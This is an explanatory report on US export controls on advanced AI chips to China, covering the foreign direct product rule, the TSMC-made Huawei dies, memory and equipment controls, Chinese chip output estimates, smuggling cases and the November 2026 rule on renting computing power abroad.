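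The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the AI-chip version of the foreign direct product rule to the whole world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It repealed most of the rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster calls a major development. A TSMC-made AI chip above the threshold is now subject to the EAR wherever it goes, even if its first buyer needs no licence.

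### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

The rule does not help if the foundry does not know whose chip it is making. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. According to TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine*, Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed it to TSMC as its own. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei.

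Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that the chip Sophgo ordered closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei. Judging by later performance estimates, each die had a TPP of about 6,000, so since October 2022 TSMC would have needed a licence to make it for any Chinese customer in the data-centre business, whether or not it knew Huawei was involved.

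Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained differ by about half:

- Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. That is enough for a million Ascend 910Cs, the later model that combines two dies.
- Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put it at more than 2.9 million. They work for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.
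- Lennart Heim, then at the American research institute RAND, estimated about 3 million, enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million 910Cs.

A 910C does about 80% as much arithmetic as an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, so the dies were equivalent to between 800,000 and 1.2 million H100s. That is about as much as Huawei is likely to produce in all of 2026. Patel and colleagues say this stock sustained Huawei's AI chip production through 2024 and 2025, while SMIC learned to make the dies.

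TSMC cut off Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping 7-nanometre and more advanced AI chips to China, and in January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List. In April 2025 Claims Journal carried a Reuters report that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Since the legal limit is twice the value of the sales, that figure implies sales of at least $500 million. BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty since then. A larger fine would probably not have stopped TSMC from filling the order, because it already had strong commercial reasons to refuse and needed a better way to tell who its customer was.

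### Making the foundry prove the chip is harmless

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) requires a foundry to presume that any logic chip (one that does arithmetic rather than storing data) it makes at 16 nanometres or below is a data-centre AI chip above the threshold, and so needs a licence for China. BIS previously had to show that a chip was too fast, but the foundry or the packager, the company that encloses finished dies and connects them to other parts, must now show that it is not.

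ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes three ways to do so. A designer that BIS has approved or authorised could attest that the chip is below the limits. The foundry could package the chip itself, outside China, and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). Or a packager on a BIS list could make the same attestation. The limit applies to the whole package because a buyer could otherwise order several small dies and have them joined into one large chip, which is roughly how Huawei built the 910C.

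In November 2026, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed the two routes that depended on counting transistors to designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. Those countries include China and now also five where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, among them Singapore and Malaysia. Morrison Foerster add that the location of the parent company's headquarters counts too. A Chinese designer can therefore no longer get round the presumption with a subsidiary in Singapore. It now needs either approval by BIS or an individual licence, and The Straits Times reported that the list of approved designers includes Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek but no company from mainland China.

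Before the change, some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process. TSMC's guidance now generally limits them to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. In the South Korean newspaper ETNews, 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, counted six Korean companies, including Samsung, among the 24 approved packagers, and wrote that small designers without BIS approval had mainly used the closed routes. A start-up in Malaysia with no Chinese links now faces the same presumption as one in Shenzhen.

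The change may also affect AI chip production inside China. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that Xiaomi and Oppo, two Chinese phone makers, had their own processors made at TSMC, which left more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. If the presumption pushes phone chips back to SMIC, they will compete with Ascend dies for the same production lines. That would matter most if those lines were the scarcest part of Chinese AI chip production, which they currently are not.

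### Memory, machines and the exempt allies

The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, and HBM shortens the wait by stacking memory dies and placing them beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended export controls to HBM, including memory made in Korea with American equipment.

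BIS announced the rule on 2 December and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month. With earlier sales and other suppliers included, China obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. The press had reported for months that the rule was coming, so Chinese buyers had time to prepare.

The same rule created a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking machines. A machine made with American technology in South Korea, Israel or Singapore now needs a licence to be shipped to an advanced chip factory in China. BIS exempted machines from about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls on chipmaking equipment. The exemption covers much of what China would want to buy, because ASML and Tokyo Electron, two of the largest suppliers outside the United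 States, are based in those two countries.

BIS could have claimed jurisdiction over most of these machines because they contain American parts. It held back largely for diplomatic reasons, but controlling every machine with an American component would also give Dutch and Japanese companies a strong reason to design those components out, which would gradually weaken the rule.

Patel and colleagues think relying on Dutch and Japanese controls has too many drawbacks. They report that these controls often come six months after the American ones or not at all, and that neither country controls re-exports as the United States does, so a machine can reach China through a third country. During the delay, Chinese factories order years' worth of equipment, while American toolmakers have to refuse their orders. They add that ASML's NXT:1980 machine, which China could still buy, can produce 7-nanometre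 chips, though at a higher cost. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier.

### What China can make in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, compared the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia's. Epoch measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would have the same TPP.

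| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a current top chip, in quadrillions of 4-bit operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |
| Transistors per square millimetre on the latest process | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of the range Epoch AI considers plausible. Huawei is the largest Chinese producer, though competitors such as Cambricon add to the country's total. Epoch AI expects the gap in real performance to be wider than these figures, because Nvidia's software makes better use of its chips. Huawei's lower price narrows the gap. If an Ascend 950 costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, the Nvidia chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and has about the same memory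 speed per dollar.

The makeup of the 1.5 million chips also shows how much the memory controls still matter. About 430,000 use foreign HBM that was stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000. The remaining 750,000 are 950PR chips, which use slower, cheaper memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a query, when the chip processes the user's text, because that stage depends less on memory speed.

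This is more than some experts expected. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that without smuggling China would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025, and that without more foreign HBM Huawei could not make even a million. They considered the slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has instead nearly doubled the number of its chips, half of which use that slower memory. Computing power grew more slowly than the number of chips, because a 950PR does only about 60 per cent as much arithmetic as a 910C. Patel and colleagues underestimated Huawei's ability to design around a shortage, but they were probably right that the shortage was the main constraint.

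At its September 2026 conference, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the 960 would go on sale in 2027.

### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

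Critics of the controls argue that they have given China a chip industry it would otherwise have taken much longer to build. Before 2019, Huawei bought its best chips from TSMC and Chinese AI companies bought theirs from Nvidia, so neither had much reason to accept a worse domestic product. The controls turned every large Chinese AI company into a likely customer of Huawei or Cambricon, and the revenue pays for the next generation of chips. Z.AI, for example, trains and serves models on Chinese chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described the two companies as about to dominate the market for AI servers in China. In the autumn of 2026, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's there (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

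That is good evidence that the controls changed who sells chips in China, but weaker evidence that China has more computing power as a result. Huawei can lead a market that Nvidia has largely left while supplying much less computing power than Nvidia would have. Beijing also wanted a domestic chip industry before the controls, and set up its national chip fund in 2014, five years before BIS listed Huawei. It has since discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips. Some of the growth that critics attribute to the controls would therefore have happened anyway.

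Patel and colleagues estimated what Huawei could have made without the controls on memory. With enough HBM for every die that Chinese factories could produce, they calculated, it would have made 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. The 2026 figure is uncertain because their forecast for that year with the controls was far too low. But even if the true figure were 3 million, it would be twice what Huawei is likely to make. The calculation also leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies would have bought if the United States had allowed it.

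The controls matter less for a single training run than these totals suggest. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, running for 90 days at 40 per cent efficiency, performs about 3 × 10^26 operations, ten times as many as the training run worked out earlier. Such a cluster would take about a ninth of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. One Chinese developer with government support could assemble it from domestic chips, though it would need about 200,000 of the newest Ascends and a great deal of electricity, and weaker software would probably reduce the efficiency. Five or six developers would find this much harder to do in the same year while also running experiments and serving customers. Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model, so the quality of the chips matters as well as their number.

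The strength of the critics' argument depends partly on which years one cares about. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories learn to make more of it. Huawei's larger problem will then be the speed of each chip, because SMIC cannot print transistors as small as TSMC's. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking layers of logic, but does not expect to do so in an Ascend chip until 2030. Epoch AI puts Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia until at least then. If the investment that the controls provoked eventually gives China a chip industry that needs nothing from abroad, that will probably happen after 2030, and the foreign direct product rule will then have little left to control.

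## How advanced chips still reach Chinese developers

The foreign direct product rule puts nearly every leading AI chip under the EAR, but many of those chips still reach Chinese developers. Some are sold under licences granted by Washington. Chinese companies have bought others through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and American officials disagree about whether those purchases were legal. The rest are diverted from their declared buyers to forbidden ones, usually by smuggling.

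### Licensed sales and Beijing's refusal

Nvidia's H20 and H200 belong to its Hopper generation, which came before its Blackwell and Rubin chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay under the US export limits of October 2023. In April 2025 the US government told the company it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and that August it began granting licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and sales never recovered.

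The H200 is far more powerful. It computes as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and BIS changed its rules to match in January 2026. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimated that the change could permit exports of up to a million chips. It also found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters mainly used chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, so the H200 is still good enough to train frontier models.

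According to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring them into the United States and pay a 25 per cent tariff before sending them to China. This lets Washington take a share of the sale even though the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

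Beijing then held up the trade until August 2026, when it approved the first imports, for ByteDance and Tencent, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The US was thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, but gave no reason.

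Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion would pay for only 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales to China, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

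As of December 2026, American rules still allow licences for the H20 and H200, but Nvidia is shipping neither. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). If the chips in Hong Kong exist and Beijing releases them, Chinese companies would gain about 600,000 H100-equivalents. For comparison, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 in 2026, though other forecasts are lower.

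### Were purchases by subsidiaries ever legal?

As written, the October 2023 rule already covered these purchases, because it extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere whose parent is headquartered in China.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved some older licence requirements to a different part of the regulations. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule but did not replace it, so distributors and server assemblers began to ask whether the older requirements had lapsed too. Meanwhile, subsidiaries of Chinese companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan obtained advanced chips, and some argued or assumed that they needed no licence.

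On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It alleged that the administration had left Chinese companies free to buy the best American chips abroad. Two days later, BIS published guidance that exporters must get a licence for chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin if the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese. BIS maintained that this had been the law since November 2023. Bloomberg then reported that some officials privately believed their own policy had left a gap.

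BIS has the better argument on the text. Declining to enforce a rule does not repeal it, and the 2025 announcement did not give Chinese-owned companies permission to buy. But an exporter could reply that BIS had publicly promised not to enforce the rule that now contained the requirement. American courts expect an agency to give fair notice of what it forbids before punishing anyone, so the ambiguity would make penalties harder to defend.

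The argument now matters mainly for sales in the year before the guidance. The November 2026 rules apply to subsidiaries explicitly.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Researchers have to estimate smuggling from known cases. Using a probabilistic model, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training compute that China acquired that year, but the plausible range was 1 to 40 per cent.

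Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and draws on more evidence. Indictments and press investigations suggested that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of chips had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimated the total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90 per cent confidence. Its median estimate was 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

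That range is wide largely because nobody can directly measure what share of smuggling becomes public. The median implies that investigators and reporters had found traces of a little under half of it, while the top of the range implies less than a fifth. Estimates have also risen as more cases have come out. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put the likely number of smuggled chips only in the tens of thousands.

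Customs data offer limited evidence of smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese importers had little reason to hide the servers, because the law forbidding the trade was American. But two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons. For example, an importer may record where goods were made, while an exporter records where they are going next. Epoch AI therefore calls the gap only "consistent with" smuggling worth about $3 billion.

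### Proof, charges and accusations

American prosecutions give the firmest evidence, though the largest case rests on charges:

| Case | Goods | Value | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hao Global, Texas | Nvidia H100 and H200 chips | At least $160 million | The company and its owner pleaded guilty |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Nvidia A100, H100 and H200 chips | About $3.9 million in payments from China | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 |
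| Three people, March 2026 | Servers with advanced AI chips | $2.5 billion | Prosecutors charged all three |

The $2.5 billion figure appears in Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report. The alleged scheme is more than 15 times the size of the one Hao Global admitted. Prosecutors have also alleged in an indictment that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, helped divert American technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

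The White House has gone further than prosecutors by accusing a frontier developer by name. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot, the Beijing company that had just released the model Kimi K3, had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan 2026, *White House*). The GB300 is part of the Blackwell line, which Nvidia may not sell to Chinese companies. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling an American model.

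Kratsios made two claims about chips, and they need different evidence. If Moonshot acquired the servers, someone probably broke the export rules, either by smuggling them or by selling to a Chinese-owned buyer without a licence. If it only used chips in a Thai data centre, it may have been renting them, which the rules did not clearly forbid until November 2026. Kratsios's social media post may rest on intelligence he cannot publish, but outsiders cannot test its claims as they could evidence in a trial. He wrote only that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips for training.

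For years Nvidia played down the smuggling of its chips. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and the company has argued that smuggled chips are a poor investment because it will not service them. On 3 December 2026 Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate Banking Committee, as quoted in Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards, and he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

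Senators from both parties were unconvinced. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, Newsweek reported that week. Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens but does little to establish its scale, because he gave no number to compare with Epoch AI's range.

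### Why enforcement is hard

BIS relies on export control officers, its staff in foreign cities, to visit buyers and check that controlled goods are at the locations listed in the paperwork. It had roughly a dozen in 2024. In 2023 a single officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, the region through which much of the alleged traffic passes.

An officer who visits a buyer may find a real data centre and a genuine purchase, because chips are often diverted in a later sale. Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies that build servers, such as Dell and Supermicro. These companies sell to distributors, who may sell to smaller resellers. The manufacturer may never have heard of the third or fourth buyer, and each seller can show a signed promise from the next one. BIS can fine a company that broke the rules by mistake, but prosecutors must prove that a defendant broke them wilfully,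 and the witnesses and records may be in several countries.

The financial incentives favour smugglers. In the Hao Global case, authorities recovered less than a third of the value of the chips the company admitted exporting unlawfully. In the $2.5 billion case, a middleman who kept 10 per cent would have made $250 million, nearly three times the 2025 budget of BIS's enforcement arm. The final buyer in China loses nothing unless someone intercepts the shipment.

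BIS can also act against companies without waiting for a trial. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms while federal investigators looked into whether chips had been rerouted unlawfully. Such restrictions can quickly stop a known reseller, but a new company can take its place.

### Asking the chip where it is

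Location checks would partly replace in-person inspections. A trusted server at a known address sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes.

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a signal to a chip whose owner has declared it to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. If the reply arrives in 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip might be in Shenzhen or just on a slow network, so the server would have to try again or officials would have to visit the declared site. A smuggler can also keep the chip offline,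 in which case the check would show that it was missing but not where it had gone.

The technique cannot identify who is using a chip. A Chinese developer renting a server in Malaysia would pass every check.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, and lets it choose among several kinds, including location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that regular inspections give a dishonest owner time to move things around, a problem that nuclear inspectors avoid by arriving at short notice.

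The chip industry has fought the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Three companies that wrote to Congress in favour of the bill develop location-tracking technology, so they have a commercial interest in it.

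A better objection to compulsory checks is that they would give Beijing another reason to keep American chips out, which would cost Nvidia sales and send more customers to Huawei. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features. This objection matters little unless Washington wants China to keep buying H200s.

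Congress moved the bill into the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. It also added a measure on chipmaking equipment and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Beijing objected in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that by 9 December 2026 all three were in the House's final version, which Congress was expected to pass within days.

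### The gap in computing power

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of China's total stock of advanced chips at the end of 2025. The nearly 300,000 traceable smuggled chips equalled about a quarter of the chips China had acquired legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources. Adding the median smuggling estimate gives a total of about 1.9 million, and the low and high estimates give 1.5 million and 2.8 million.

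In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5 per cent of the cumulative world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. China's share was therefore somewhere between 7 and 14 per cent. American companies owned most of the rest, and they are adding to it quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU, the AI chip it makes with Google, which is more than China's whole estimated stock at the end of 2025.

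Some analysts expect the gap to widen. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that, even on generous assumptions, Huawei's output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot find out how much computing power China is using unless suppliers have to identify their customers. Chips that a Chinese company owns or rents in Malaysia do not count as chips in China, though they can train the same models. Counting all the chips Chinese developers can use, including those abroad, would narrow the gap, but nobody has measured well by how much.

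### The gap between the best models

The gap between the best Chinese and American models is much smaller. Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. That spring, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing office, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months.

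Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, and the government testers also used unpublished questions. American companies may also have stronger models that they have not released, in which case comparisons of released models understate their lead. In July, Kimi K3 led some in Silicon Valley to think the gap was closing, and Kratsios's accusations followed within days.

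Computing power sold worldwide grows about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the world's stock is about two and a half years behind the world total, yet Chinese models trail by well under a year. Opponents of the controls conclude that computing power matters less than Washington assumed and that Chinese engineers have made up the difference with better methods. Supporters reply that smuggled chips, rented chips and copying from American models explain much of how China has kept up. It is unclear how much each factor contributed, because the developers do not publish full accounts of where they train.

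At the median estimate, enough chips have been smuggled to fill six clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size calculated earlier for one large training run. The chips are spread among many owners, and some may run models rather than train them. But a developer needs only one such cluster, so smuggling well below the median estimate could still supply a frontier training run.

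## Renting computing power in third countries

A developer that rents chips abroad does not need to smuggle them into its own country. In March 2025 Chinese engineers travelled to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in EdgeProp's *Malaysia’s data centre project pipeline unaffected*. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for training AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres. A finished model is small enough to carry home on one drive.

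### Why renting was not an export

The EAR apply when an item leaves the United States (an export), passes from one foreign country to another (a re-export), or changes its user or use within one foreign country (an in-country transfer). A customer who rents computing power sends data and a program and gets back results, while the chip stays where it is.

In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also did not treat a foreigner's use of a program running on an American server as an export, as long as the foreigner could not download the program.

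These opinions mattered little until BIS began controlling AI chips in October 2022. After that, a Malaysian company could lawfully buy a thousand H100s and rent them to a laboratory in Beijing that was barred from buying them itself. The laboratory could not lawfully buy them through a foreign subsidiary either, at least on the reading of the law that BIS confirmed in May 2026. The law therefore treated owning and renting very differently, even though a customer who rents a whole hall of servers for three years gets much the same use of them as an owner would.

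In 2021, before the chip controls existed, Beijing published a three-year plan that urged Chinese data centre operators to expand overseas, especially in countries that had joined its Belt and Road investment programme, such as Malaysia (The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025)).

BIS addressed part of the problem in January 2026, when it opened the way for H200-class sales to China. A Federal Register (2026) notice required buyers, as a condition, to screen their remote users and keep out unauthorised ones. This requirement did not address data centres in other countries.

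### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress thought BIS needed a new law. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, so that BIS could require licences for remote access as well as for exports, re-exports and transfers. It covers foreign persons of concern who use a controlled item over a network from another location. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The Act is not one of the three chip measures, described earlier, that went into the annual defence bill.

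BIS went ahead without it, and Commerce issued the rule under the 2018 Act as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the rule was issued days after Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang left after reports about his personal life, including a reported relationship with Alice Huang of the Singapore company Megaspeed, and Nvidia reinstated him later that month.

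Because the 2018 Act does not mention remote access, BIS had to attach its rule to the chips in the data centre.

### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

Under the end-use control, a supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or others the rule covers. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total across all the chips serving those companies.

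Several features make the control harder to avoid:

- **Linked data centres.** BIS adds up the chips in separate buildings if the operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- **Later changes of use.** If a data centre starts serving a Chinese customer above the threshold after it has received its chips, the owner or operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if that company had no part in the original sale.
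- **No minimum American content.** A supplier cannot rely on the de minimis rule by building a covered US-origin chip into a foreign-made server.

Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Suppose an operator in Johor, Malaysia, orders 4,000 chips for a single customer, a two-month-old Singapore company with no staff. A firm in Shenzhen pays the customer's deposit. The operator could not defend itself by saying that it never asked who owned the customer. But if the customer had forged its ownership records and paid from a Singapore bank, a careful operator might have no knowledge of the real owner, and would then have broken no rule.

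Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This threat to cut off their next chips is milder than the fines and prison terms that normally follow a breach of the EAR. BIS may doubt that continuing an old service counts as a transfer, since neither the user nor the use has changed. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

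BIS reviews applications under the end-use control case by case. The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil does not apply to American-owned buyers if the supplier files reports, which gives American cloud companies in Johor an advantage over their local competitors. The American companies still need a licence under the end-use control if they rent too much to Chinese customers.

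BIS also warns governments in the rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a worse status in the American export control system.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. About 760 H100s therefore reach the threshold. The newer B300 does 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 54,000, so about 222 of them, or 28 of the usual eight-chip servers, reach it.

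The AI Diffusion Rule would have been more generous to small buyers. It treated purchases of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, as low risk, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. Its limit counted the chips a single buyer received in a year, while the new limit counts the chips used for Chinese customers.

DeepSeek published the details of how it trained V3, which it released in December 2024. It used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for China with slower connections but the same arithmetic speed in this format. Together they had a TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the threshold. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months. A developer that rented 750 H100s, just under the threshold, could do the same training in about five months at the same efficiency.

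However, V3 is no longer near the frontier. The run of 3 × 10^26 operations worked out earlier, which takes 90 days on 100,000 H100s, would take about 33 years on 750. The threshold therefore prevents a frontier training run in a single rented data centre, but it still allows a Chinese developer to train smaller models, adapt existing ones and test new methods.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International has subsidiaries in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Johnson wrote that Alice Huang reportedly helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information reported that her ties to Jensen Huang made possible more than $7 billion in sales to China. The two figures may cover different chips or periods. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

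The diversion that American prosecutors allege would be smuggling. According to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), the New York Times found a different arrangement, in which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian company YTL.

If Alibaba only rented those chips, the arrangement was probably lawful before November 2026, given the 2009 and 2014 opinions. If Speedmatrix bought them for Alibaba and Alibaba controlled them, Speedmatrix was closer to a purchasing agent, and BIS could argue that the sale needed a licence. Which case applies depends on contracts the companies have not published.

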